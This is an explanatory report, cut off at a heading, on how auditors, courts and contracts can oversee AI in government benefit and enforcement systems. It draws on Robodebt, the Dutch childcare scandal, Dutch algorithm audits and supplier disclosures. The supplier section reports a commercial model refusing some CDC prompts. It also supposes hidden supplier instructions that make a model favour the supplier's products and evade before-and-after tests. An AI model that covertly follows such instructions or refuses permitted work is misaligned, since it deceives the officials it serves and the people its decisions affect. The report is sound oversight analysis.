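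The ruling does not settle the position of inspectors general, because it decides only the case of Federal Trade Commission members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Inspectors general already had less protection, since the president could remove them without proving misconduct. But the ruling makes it riskier for Congress to give them stronger job protection, and it may help opponents of the rule that the president must notify Congress before removing them.

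*Storch et al. v. Hegseth et al. Amicus Brief* (2025), filed by the conservative advocacy group America First Legal in the inspectors' lawsuit, contends that inspectors general are principal officers with broad executive powers and that the notice law changes nothing. If courts accept that description, the reasoning in *Slaughter* closely fits inspectors general. However, the Court linked executive power to carrying out Congress's mandates against private parties, while inspectors general mostly examine the government itself and can only recommend changes. This distinction is imperfect because they also investigate contractors and other outsiders.

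The Court also left open whether a president may directly remove "inferior officers", such as officials appointed by an agency head. That category could include inspectors general at smaller agencies. *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, a post on the law journal blog Notice & Comment, describes at-will removal of agency heads as plausibly correct but identifies "serious ambiguities" in the Court's wider theory.

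Most audit staff are career civil servants, so their job protection matters too. In October 2026, District Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the main civil service law usurps presidential power (Wagner 2026, *Judge*). Congress could also protect audits through procedural rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for agencies' work. A law requiring agencies to keep AI logs and publish replies to audits would therefore probably hold up better in court than a ban on firing auditors.

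It is hard to tell how the dismissals affected AI oversight. TIGTA still published critical findings in 2026, but nobody can count the audits that offices may have avoided out of caution.

### Skills, logs and advice that agencies can ignore

To re-run a model, an auditor needs someone who understands it and someone at the audited agency who can explain it. The IRS's research and analytics unit, which has to supply the missing documentation, lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part-time, according to FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency's 'AI efforts will not succeed,' GAO says* (2026). Officials said the agency gave other work to many of the AI staff who remained or returned. In November, TIGTA also found that total staffing across the wider agency was in line with historical levels but that rapid cuts had driven out many experienced employees, according to Heckman's *IRS workforce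 issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (2026).

A department could lend data scientists from a central pool to its auditors, which would help small offices that rarely audit AI. These data scientists should not audit systems they helped build.

Even skilled auditors depend on logs. According to TIGTA's *Compliance Data Warehouse Security Needs Improvement* (2024), the IRS has to record audit trails that can be checked for signs of inappropriate activity in its data warehouse. A security trail can show who opened a taxpayer's record. To reconstruct an AI recommendation, auditors also need to know which passages the model received, which version of the model was used and what the official changed afterwards. If the supplier holds those logs, the contract has to give auditors access to them.

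In *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated To Ensure the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), TIGTA, the inspector general for the IRS, recommended that the agency use its internet traffic logs to identify and restrict access to outside AI sites, so that staff did not leak confidential information. An auditor could use the same logs to find unregistered tools and learn where staff rely on chatbots without telling their managers. To protect employees' privacy, the audit could count visits by office instead of by person.

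The agency does not have to follow such advice. TIGTA made that recommendation in November 2024, along with one to speed up a new governance structure for AI. The inspectors general's shared website still listed both as open a year later. The IRS did not introduce its AI governance policy until February 2026.

A good reason to keep audit recommendations advisory is that auditors who could order an office to redesign its system would later have to judge their own design. But a department can attach consequences to a missed deadline without giving auditors that power. For example, it could require the office to suspend the system unless the minister publishes a reason for continuing. Ministers would dislike signing such statements, so offices would have a stronger reason to finish the work on time.

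### AI on both sides of the audit

Auditors have started to use AI. The inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire responses and physical observations from inspections of healthcare facilities (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). This could let a small team cover more hospitals, but inspectors may rely on AI output they haven't verified, as a caseworker may when signing a refusal. If one nurse in 60 interviews describes a dangerous practice, a summary of common themes may omit her account.

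The problem gets worse when the audited office and its auditor use similar models, because both may overlook the same evidence. Suppose a benefit system makes 50 errors in every 1,000 decisions. An AI checker with different weaknesses finds 40 of them, so the auditors report an error rate of 4 per cent. A checker built on the same model as the benefit system finds only 10, so the auditors report 1 per cent, and the system looks more reliable because the audit was worse.

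The auditors can correct for this by having people review a random sample of the decisions that the checker passed. In the second case, 40 of those 990 decisions are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain about four errors on average, enough to show that the 1 per cent figure is probably too low. Buying the checker from another supplier may also help, though models from different companies can still share training data and tendencies.

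Agencies may also use AI to write the evidence that auditors read. FedScoop reported that the IRS plans an agentic tool that looks for compliance failures in the code for its cloud systems and produces "audit-ready narratives" for employees to review. These narratives could save auditors days of work, but auditors should still be able to open the raw records, because a tool that misses a failure will also leave it out of the narrative.

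### Can compliance rules help people evade them?

Audits work best when the rules are clear and the records consistent. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), Andrew Peterson of the University of Poitiers argues that these same qualities can help a later government abuse the system by learning which harmful actions will pass review. His concern does not extend to open lawbreaking, which good records make easier to catch.

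Laws leave many cases open to dispute, so officials who want to use AI have to turn broad legal language into thresholds, tests and required reasons. Peterson uses the term "alignment surface" for the resulting boundary between what passes review and what triggers a challenge. Insiders can probe this boundary by submitting a proposal, seeing why the review flagged it and trying again.

Suppose a new minister wants fewer disability awards in districts that support the opposition. An instruction naming the districts would fail at once, but the minister's staff could try a rule about travel to assessment centres, then one about the age of medical reports, until they found one that passed and affected mostly the same people. An automated process removes much of the resistance found in an office run by people, where the minister would have to persuade many officials to go along and some might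 refuse or talk to a journalist.

Peterson models this as a search. Leaving out vulnerabilities that exist without AI, the basic version simplifies to

*P = 1 − (1 − q × d)^(m × n)*

where *P* is the chance that at least one harmful action succeeds. An attempt has a probability *q* of passing review and being seriously harmful, and a probability *d* of then lasting long enough to matter. The government can make *m* attempts at each of *n* decision points. The table uses invented numbers, with 20 decision points throughout.

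| Situation | Attempts per decision point | *q × d* | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special safeguards | 10 | 1% | 87% |
| Limit on attempts | 2 | 1% | 33% |
| Faster appeals halve *d* | 10 | 0.5% | 63% |
| Both, and less useful feedback halves *q* | 2 | 0.25% | 10% |

The three changes correspond to Peterson's proposed safeguards. Access controls would limit how many versions political leaders can submit. Separating the people who evaluate proposals from those who deploy them would make it harder to turn feedback into a working plan. Courts and appeal bodies with enough staff could reverse harmful actions before they did lasting damage.

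Peterson also argues that standardisation can help at first and hurt later. Suppose an office with few written procedures has a 50 per cent chance of open abuse and a 10 per cent chance of abuse that passes review. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 55 per cent. Basic procedures might change the figures to 20 and 15 per cent, lowering that chance to 32 per cent. Much stricter standardisation might reduce open abuse only slightly more, to 15 per cent, but raise abuse that passes review to 40 per cent, so the chance of at least one would rise to 49 per cent.

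Peterson separates auditability, which helps overseers, from standardised approval criteria, which help insiders learn what will pass. In the model, more auditability always reduces risk, so the argument does not count against keeping records. But reforms often bring both auditability and standardised criteria, and a later government may find it too hard to undo the parts that make abuse easier.

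The model contains no data, and its main result depends on the assumption that stable criteria make probing more successful. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. Clearer rules could also settle disputed cases and leave less room for abuse, and Peterson accepts that the danger could disappear if this happened fast enough. But the simple formula could understate the risk, because many offices share the same tools and a trick that works in one may work in others.

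Claimants need the approval criteria to contest a refusal, so hiding them would be a poor solution. An office could publish its rules but keep its test cases secret and change the test cases regularly. It could also save every rejected draft. Peterson expects probing to leave traces such as repeated rewording around the approval criteria, so 15 versions of one instruction in a week would give auditors a reason to investigate. The auditors would have to be independent of the new government, which might otherwise dismiss them before they read the drafts.

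## National audit offices and courts

Auditors who work outside the executive are harder for a government to remove than those inside it. A national audit office, also called a supreme audit institution, is independent of the public bodies it audits and usually reports to the legislature (Genaro-Moya, López-Hernández and Godz, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Sector Auditing*). In the United States, the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO) serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove the office-holder. Board members of the Netherlands Court of Audit serve until retirement age.

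When national auditors examine a disability benefit system, the minister cannot choose their questions or edit their report. The auditors normally have a legal right to demand the records, and journalists and opposition politicians can read the findings, but the auditors can only recommend changes. A court can annul the refusal of a claim and order the benefits office to decide it again. If the court finds the method for deciding claims unlawful, every refusal based on it is in doubt. In some countries, including Spain, France and Morocco, the audit institution also has a judicial function, which it uses to recover misused public money.

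An audit office can start work without a complaint, while a court has to wait until somebody sues. This matters a great deal if AI takes over government decisions gradually, because a gradual change may give nobody a reason to complain.

### Twelve audit offices compare their governments

In March 2026 a group of audit offices published the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) of the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI). Israel's State Comptroller led the work, joined by the audit offices of Albania, Estonia, France, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland. Between May 2024 and December 2025 the offices voted on what to examine, chose nine topics, including national strategy, budgets, security and staff, and wrote more than 92 questions about them. The coordinators then sorted the open-ended answers under common terms to compare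 countries.

All the countries reported a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines. Without guidelines, an oversight body has few standards to hold agencies to. Fewer than half of the countries had a clearly defined AI budget. All of them relied on outside providers for computing infrastructure and were short of AI experts. Governments that measured the results of their AI projects tended to focus on efficiency more than on service quality or model performance.

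These comparisons are rough because not every office got an answer to every question, "about half" of twelve means around six countries, and a Swiss federal plan is hard to compare with a strategy for a centralised state. EUROSAI listed publication as unconfirmed for five of the national audits behind the report, which weakens them as a safeguard because audits work mainly through publicity.

The audit also measured readiness, and none of its nine topics covered whether officials still make the decisions. A country could have a strategy, a budget, guidelines and trained staff while its caseworkers approved every AI recommendation without reading it. A country with none of these might use so little AI that its officials still make the decisions themselves. The shared questions would still be a good basis for a second audit. Each office could ask how often staff reject recommendations from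 the five AI systems that affect the most people, and whether staff could work for a week without them. If several countries had bought the same product, the answers would also show whether officials in all of them were deferring to it.

### Testing the algorithms themselves

In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the government built its algorithms more around its own interests than those of citizens. The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court wrote one in consultation with many public bodies. For *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022), it tested nine algorithms of different types, all in use at the time, against those requirements.

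The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and three met its basic requirements (*Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022). One of the three matches traffic fines to number plates, one checks benefit payments, and one helps to decide whether a person is medically fit to drive. The last considerably affects people's lives and works partly without staff, so an agency can evidently automate such decisions and keep them under control.

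The other six fell short. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The police did not check for bias in the system they used to forecast where and when crime was likely. The office that manages identity data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly. It had outsourced the development and management of the software without agreeing who was responsible for what.

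The Court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The bank could return to manual work, but an office without experienced staff might not be able to.

Later checks found similar weaknesses on a larger scale. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) covered 433 AI systems that 70 organisations reported they used or had used. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems. Only 5 per cent appeared in the public algorithm register, although 167 of the 433 were still experiments. The Court also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk. In February 2026, justice ministry inspectors criticised the probation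 service for using error-ridden algorithms to assess the risk of reoffending in some 44,000 cases a year (DutchNews.nl, 2026).

In May 2026 the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined a police system called iTrechter. Motorway cameras read number plates, and the software compares vehicles' movements with profiles of criminal behaviour and reports each match as a "hit". Officers decide from experience which hits to pursue, and a hit alone does not entitle them to use police powers. The auditors checked 48 risks, and the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) concludes that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A prosecutor must approve every profile in advance, and no profile may run longer than a year.

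However, the police had not carried out the legally required privacy impact assessment. For about half of the profiles the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified the need for the personal data, and they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of answers to members of parliament.

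A finding that matters more for gradual capture is that the police do not record what happens after a hit on the profiles this motorway team uses. Nobody can therefore say how many hits officers pursued, how many they ignored, or how often a stop led to anything. Officially, an officer makes every decision, but without these figures the police cannot show how much the officer's judgment changes the outcome. This audit came closer than the other Dutch audits to measuring whether officials still decide, but it found that the necessary data did not exist.

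### Robodebt

An outside body can have all the right powers and still act too late. Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and ran on a large scale from 2016. It compared what people had told the welfare agency about their earnings with what their employers had told the tax office. The law based benefits on income in each fortnight, but the tax records covered longer periods, often a whole year. The software filled the gap with an average:

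*assumed fortnightly income = annual income / 26*

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 a fortnight, and it counts that amount as unreported income for every fortnight she claimed. She then has to find payslips, sometimes several years old, to show that she owes nothing.

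In 2021, a federal judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. The first known warning came in late 2014, before the scheme existed, when a government lawyer advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. Officials went ahead, and the proposal that reached ministers in 2015 stated that the scheme needed no new law.

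Recipients and welfare groups protested from the end of 2016. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated and reported in April 2017. The report accepted that the software calculated debts accurately from the information it had, and recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but did not settle whether the debts were lawful. The Royal Commission, which reported on the scheme in July 2023, found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office, and such concealment makes the power to demand records much less useful.

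Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases from March 2017 that an income average alone could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher and more public forum, but the agency did not appeal and continued to send notices. The tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other recipients could not easily rely on them.

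Litigation ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid brought a case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized to cover a supposed debt. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from income averages alone, and a few days later it conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was invalid. By then, almost five years had passed since the lawyer's warning and more than two and a half since Carney's first ruling.

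### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked later whether they were entitled to it. If a parent could not prove all her costs, the office often reclaimed the entire allowance for the year. For example, a parent might have €10,000 in costs, receive €9,000 towards them, and be able to document €9,800. Under this all-or-nothing rule she would owe the full €9,000, rather than the €180 she would owe under a proportional rule.

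The office also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childminding. Tens of thousands of families suffered, many of them on low incomes or from ethnic minorities, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). One mother, Chermaine Leysner, received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her allowance going back to 2008.

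Parents and their lawyers objected for years. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax office, wrote that parents in one of the group investigations deserved compensation, but her superiors disregarded her advice. That August the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the same investigation, which covered about 230 families, and also called for compensation. The tax office did not pay it at the time.

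The courts were part of the failure. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted for years that the law required full repayment. It changed its position in October 2019, after sustained pressure from two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws. The government resigned in January 2021. A later parliamentary inquiry found that cabinet and parliament had failed citizens, that agencies had acted unlawfully and that the judiciary had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

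Officials at the tax office chose the indicators for its risk model, including nationality, and the model's weights came from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. The model's scores determined which applications staff would check, and staff then decided whom to pursue, under a rule that judges upheld. Politico wrote that the office had used a "self-learning algorithm" to create risk profiles. The phrase has some basis in how the weights were set, but it wrongly suggests that the model rewrote its own rules and pursued families by itself. Some of the worst group investigations began with suspicions about a childminding agency, which did not require a model.

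The tax office also kept secret blacklists of suspected fraudsters for two decades, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. People could not find out why they were listed or defend themselves. Being listed raised a family's risk score, so the calculated score an official saw could partly reflect a colleague's unproven suspicion.

| | Robodebt | Childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Averaged income and generated debt notices | Scored applications so that staff could choose which to check |
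| What people decided | To treat an average as proof unless the recipient disproved it | To reclaim a full year's allowance over small gaps in the evidence |
| Did it learn from data? | No | Yes, from past cases that officials had labelled |
| What better software would have changed | Very little, since the arithmetic was correct | Fewer checks prompted by nationality, but the same harsh repayments |

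Software made both policies worse. It let the Australian agency raise more debts than its staff could ever have raised by hand, and it directed Dutch officials towards foreigners. Such practices continued even after the Dutch government resigned. The country's privacy authority concluded in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

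### When nobody has a letter to show a judge

In both scandals, ministers and senior officials wanted savings or a tough line on fraud, and they kept their influence over the policy throughout, so neither was a case of gradual capture. The scandals are better evidence about outside oversight, which took years to work even though the victims had letters stating a sum of money and many could show from their own payslips or receipts that the sum was wrong.

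Slow capture would usually leave much weaker evidence. Suppose the benefit system gradually narrows what counts as being unable to walk a short distance. Each refused claimant receives a plausible decision with decent reasons. A judge hearing an appeal sees only that claimant's file and may well find the decision lawful. If the system became more generous instead, nobody would appeal, even though a choice that belongs to parliament or the minister would still have passed to a machine or its supplier.

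Courts can sometimes intervene without an individual victim. In February 2020, civil society groups persuaded a court in The Hague to strike down the legal basis for SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to flag people for fraud investigations. The judges held that the law violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. US federal courts would probably dismiss such a case, because plaintiffs there normally have to show a concrete injury.

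An audit office is better placed than a court to detect AI taking over government decisions, because it can sample from thousands of decisions, including favourable ones, and compare this year's with those from five years ago. It still needs a benchmark, which parliament could supply by asking for an annual report on how often officials depart from AI recommendations in the largest benefit and enforcement systems.

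### A dossier on every model

American courts review an agency's decision mainly on its administrative record, the documents and reasons that the agency had before it. If an AI model did part of the reasoning, the record may not show how the model did it. Caputo proposes that agencies add a "Model and System Dossier" whenever they rely on an AI system to make rules or decide cases.

For the benefit system, the dossier would describe what the model does, where its training data came from, how accurate it is for different groups of claimants and how it fails when people try to mislead it. It would contain a monitoring plan, a log of every change and the names of the officials responsible. If the supplier kept something secret, the agency would have to state what was missing and why. Caputo would also have the agency report whether human reviewers actually use the discretion they formally have,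 which the Dutch police could not say about iTrechter.

Much of Caputo's proposal resembles the OMB rules that already bind federal agencies, but those rules create no rights for the public. Under the proposal, a claimant's lawyer could ask a judge to set aside a refusal because the agency had tested the model poorly or ignored a known weakness. Systems with little effect on people would need only a short dossier.

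A second part of the proposal would require the agency to update the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effect whenever the model changed materially. Caputo would count a change as material if it shifts approval rates, makes the model rely on different factors or treat groups differently, or replaces its basic design. He describes this duty as lighter than notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft rule and answers the public's objections. But he also writes that the ordinary procedure for amending a rule should apply when an update changes the standard in practice. An agency would need to know which procedure applied, because the full one can take years and the supplier may have retired the model by then.

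The trigger could also miss slow change. Suppose an agency treats a 10 per cent rise in refusals as material. One update that raised refusals by a fifth would count. Twelve monthly updates that each raised them by 2 per cent would not, though together they would have a larger effect:

*1.02¹² − 1 ≈ 0.27, or 27 per cent*

The agency could close this gap by comparing each new version with the last one it told the public about, instead of with last month's. A harder problem is that influence can shift while the model stays the same. If caseworkers stop reading the medical evidence, the trigger won't detect it because the model hasn't been updated. The agency would need a separate trigger for a sharp fall in the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch.

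The third part, "deference to audit", concerns how judges treat the agency's evidence. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the deference that courts had given to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Caputo proposes a different kind of deference, in which courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and had independent auditors confirm that it met a set standard. A claimant could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as bias that the audit had missed. Units inside the agency would do some of the auditing, GAO and the inspectors general would check from outside, and a central office would review the systems that affect people most.

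Few agencies have a reason to pay for good audits today, and Caputo's scheme would give them one. It would also give whoever writes the audit standard great influence. An auditor applying a narrow standard could have certified Robodebt's software because its arithmetic was correct, much as the Ombudsman accepted its calculations in 2017. Judges would still decide the legal question themselves, though, and Robodebt would have failed on the law. The scheme would have helped the Dutch parents less, because the judges had accepted the rule that ruined them.

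Caputo is cautious about annulment because setting aside every decision by a system that handles millions of claims could leave people without payments while the agency started again. He would often have the court send the matter back for correction and leave the decisions in force meanwhile, unless the system had systematically refused eligible people. That seems right for payments already granted, but it leaves people who were refused waiting, so a judge could at least order the agency to reopen the cases most likely to be wrong.

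### Could AI make government easier to oversee?

Caputo traces the build-up of procedure in American government to a dilemma that began in 1887 with the railway commission, the first modern federal regulator. Difficult problems require expert agencies, but judges, legislators and citizens cannot follow expert reasoning, so they check whether the agency followed procedure. His larger argument is optimistic because he thinks AI could make the reasoning itself easier to follow.

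A congressional aide could ask an AI tool which assumptions a new regulation depends on and how the result would change if officials gave future harm a different weight. A claimant could get an explanation based on her own file and find out what other evidence would help. A second AI system could check every decision, while human auditors can check only a sample. More speculatively, researchers might learn to look inside a model and confirm which facts it used, which is not possible with a human caseworker.

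He also sets out how the argument could fail. It works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what is overseen. In symbols,

*C = k × Xᵃ*

where *C* is the cost of an audit, *X* is the complexity of the system, *k* is a constant, and *a* has to be less than 1. If complexity rises tenfold and *a* is 0.5, the cost roughly triples. If *a* is 1, the cost also rises tenfold, and the dossier becomes, in Caputo's words, "another sediment layer". Nobody has yet measured *a* for government systems.

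The argument depends heavily on reusing audits. Suppose a full evaluation of the benefit system takes 600 hours and the system decides 100,000 claims a year. One evaluation adds about 22 seconds per claim. If the supplier makes a material change every month and each change requires a complete new evaluation, the figure rises to 4.3 minutes, not far below the six minutes a caseworker spends on a file. The actual time per claim is probably between these figures, because auditors can rerun the same test cases on a new version.

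Caputo also assumes that checking an answer generally takes less work than producing one, but this is much less true of omissions. An aide who uses an AI tool to question a regulation may not notice what the tool leaves out, and the problem gets worse if the agency supplies the tool. Caputo recognises that an agency could tune its tool to play down costs, and he proposes that an outside body sample the answers. He also suggests that Congress's support agencies, including GAO, build and run such tools, which looks safer.

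The two scandals suggest that making problems easier to understand is not enough if officials do not act. Officials in Canberra had the lawyer's advice in 2014, and officials in The Hague had Palmen's memo in 2017. Both documents were short and clear, but the officials did not act on them. Caputo concedes that AI likewise cannot make Congress oversee agencies if its members would rather not. AI could have helped people outside government more. If the tribunal had published Carney's decisions, a legal aid lawyer with a tool that searched every ruling might have found them within weeks and used them for hundreds of other clients.

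### Delay, cost and refusal

The parallel audit took 20 months, and the report came out three months later. A supplier can replace a model more than once in that time. Audit offices could publish short findings on single systems as they go, as the Dutch Court did with iTrechter in a five-page section of its annual report on the justice ministry.

Lawsuits are slow too, and many people cannot afford one. A person who thinks only of her own money will sue when

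*p × D > K*

where *p* is her chance of winning, *D* is the sum at stake and *K* is what she expects to pay for the case. With an 80 per cent chance of cancelling a debt of A$2,000, she should spend no more than A$1,600, which buys very little of a lawyer's time. An agency can therefore take small unlawful sums from a great many people with little risk that any one of them will sue. Legal aid and group actions change the calculation because many claimants share the cost.

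The government can also settle a test case to avoid a ruling. Before Amato, Victoria Legal Aid sued on behalf of another Robodebt recipient, Madeleine Masterton. The agency then dropped her debt, so the court had much less reason to decide whether the method was lawful. A legislature could let judges rule on the method anyway when an agency has used it on thousands of other people.

Secrecy prevents some cases from starting, because people cannot contest automation they do not know about. Most agencies in the Australian disclosure review had disclosed none. Secrecy also weakens some cases that have begun. Dutch parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not decide people's rights. When a supplier claims that its model is a trade secret, he would have the judge and the claimant's experts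 examine it under an order not to publish the details.

AI experts are scarce. Fewer than 1 per cent of graduates specialising in AI in the United States chose government jobs over academic or private ones, according to a figure cited by Genaro-Moya and colleagues. Audit offices compete for these experts with the ministries they audit and the companies that supply those ministries. The offices in the parallel audit used some of their ten meetings for lectures on AI and to introduce auditors to AI tools. This training helps auditors ask better questions, but it will not enable them to rerun a supplier's model.

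Even a well-founded audit report can have no effect if the government rejects it. The Dutch state secretary for digitisation took immediate action after the audit of nine algorithms, but the Court called the replies from the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" because they seemed to be at odds with her plans. It asked the responsible minister to intervene. It had no power to do more, so much depends on whether parliament follows up. In June 2026 the committee for digital affairs sent the Court a long list of questions about its latest reports, including what reasons the police had given for not opening iTrechter's security to inspection. The Court answered that parts of the software were so old that the police could not always demonstrate its security, and that they intended to replace it, which they had been trying to do for five years.

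Auditors and judges also depend on what the agency can obtain. They can order the Dutch identity data office to hand over everything it knows about its passport photograph algorithm, but the office could not verify the algorithm's judgments. It had also never agreed with the developer on who was responsible for what. An agency therefore has to secure access to test results, logs and old versions of a model when it signs the contract.

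## Contracts with AI suppliers

Supplier dependence means that a government cannot inspect, change or replace an AI system because a private company controls it. The best time to prevent this is before signing the contract, when the company still wants the sale. A few years later, a government office may have moved its files into the system and let experienced caseworkers go, so the supplier has little reason to take a threat to leave seriously.

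### How a supplier shapes decisions without trying to

Suppose the benefit office rents its system from a software company, which built it on a language model from a larger AI developer. Nobody at either company cares about disability policy. The developer trains the model to be cautious about medical questions because most customers want that, and the model starts labeling more doctors' letters inconclusive. An update meant to shorten summaries removes the sentence about how far the claimant can walk. The software company deletes its logs after 30 days to save storage, so a claimant who appeals later cannot find out which documents the model received. The developer's terms of use may forbid a task the office needs. If either company withdraws its service, payments could stop.

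In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A refusal is easy to notice, but it would be much harder to detect a model that answered every question while giving slightly less weight to a family doctor's opinion.

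Officials who are lobbied usually know who wants what, but a supplier could also influence a government deliberately through hidden instructions, for example by making a model recommend the supplier's own products when a ministry asks what to buy. Investigators of deliberate influence can look for a motive, a payment or an email. Unintended influence leaves none of these, but an office can detect it by comparing decisions before and after a model update. This comparison is less reliable against hidden instructions, because the supplier can make them apply only in situations it does not cover.

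### Seven clauses

| Clause | What it prevents | Why suppliers resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit access | Officials having to trust the supplier's own account of the system | Auditors may reveal its methods to competitors or publish bad results |
| Logs | Nobody being able to reconstruct a disputed decision | Storage costs money, and logs can become evidence against the supplier |
| Notice of model changes | An unannounced update changing policy | Notice periods slow down releases |
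| Right to keep an old version | A forced switch before the office has tested the new model | Old models take up expensive computers and may have known faults |
| Export of data | The office losing its records when it leaves | Customers can leave more easily |
| Tested exit plan | Payments stopping when the service does | Rehearsals take staff time and help a competitor |
| Liability | The public paying for the supplier's mistakes | One fault can harm thousands of customers at once |

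A government office's auditors often need access to a model that the office's software supplier did not develop. If the supplier cannot inspect the model, it cannot let the auditors do so. The office can require the supplier to obtain audit rights from the developer, but a small supplier may fail to get them. A more realistic minimum is the right for the office to run its own test cases through the whole system as often as it likes and to publish the results.

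Notice of an update is most useful when the office can still run the old model. With sixty days' notice and access to both versions, it can run the auditors' comparison of old and new recommendations before it switches. Caputo's proposed duty to tell the public about material changes would depend on the notice clause, since an agency cannot report an update it doesn't know about. Permanent access to the old version would be expensive, and the model would become outdated as the law changed. A year of access is probably enough for testing and for most appeals.

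The data clause should cover the office's instructions to the model, its settings and every correction caseworkers made, as well as claimants' files. A new supplier can use the corrections to see where the old system went wrong. The old supplier may want to keep them to improve the products it sells to others.

A written plan for leaving an AI supplier may not work in practice. *Governing with AI* (Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues) describes how a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, affecting hospitals, emergency services and government agencies. When an office holds drills without AI, it should therefore also move a few hundred claims to another supplier as a trial and time how long correct payments take.

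Contracts usually cap the supplier's liability. Suppose a faulty update wrongly refuses 2,000 claims worth £3,000 each, and the cap is one year's fees, £500,000. The office has to cover £5.5 million of the £6 million loss. Unlimited liability would drive away small suppliers that cannot insure against it. A compromise is a higher cap for faults the supplier knew about or changes it failed to announce. Whatever the cap, the office should pay claimants first and settle liability with the supplier afterwards.

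### What suppliers disclose before a sale

Before buying an AI system, many American public bodies ask the supplier to describe it. The GovAI Coalition, which has more than 600 public-sector members, publishes a form for this, the AI FactSheet. It has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the form works, drawing on 39 completed FactSheets and over 20 hours of interviews with nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

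Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), then settled disagreements by discussion. Suppliers did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. They disclosed less about training data, where 22 forms got the lowest score. One supplier wrote only that customer staff had trained its model.

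Twenty-one of the forms, more than half, contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Another supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. No reported evaluation used a public dataset, so buyers could not easily compare products. Several suppliers answered the performance question with business benefits, such as a 70 to 90 per cent cut in report-writing time.

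Some officials mainly wanted to learn from the forms what problem a product would solve, and one said, "I don't care about the programming." Others wanted to judge whether a system was safe and accurate enough to buy, but most forms were too vague for that. Agencies often relied instead on general certificates, such as those for ISO standards, which provide little information about a model's bias or accuracy. The forms were more useful for starting conversations with suppliers. For example, when a supplier writes that human reviewers deal with bias, an official can ask what the reviewers do.

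Suppliers told the researchers that public records laws could reveal their answers to competitors. Many also build on other companies' models and do not know what data went into them. The coalition mostly checks whether forms are complete, not whether they are accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the answers alone, and recommend adding independent audits, pilots and tests.

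The scores measure how much suppliers disclosed, not whether it was true. The suppliers interviewed all had 200 employees or fewer, so the study provides little evidence about how the largest AI companies negotiate. It suggests that a contract could get better answers than a public form, because a supplier worried about competitors can show test results to an auditor in confidence. However, a small company cannot disclose training data it has never seen, even if a contract requires it.

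### Why buyers accept weak terms

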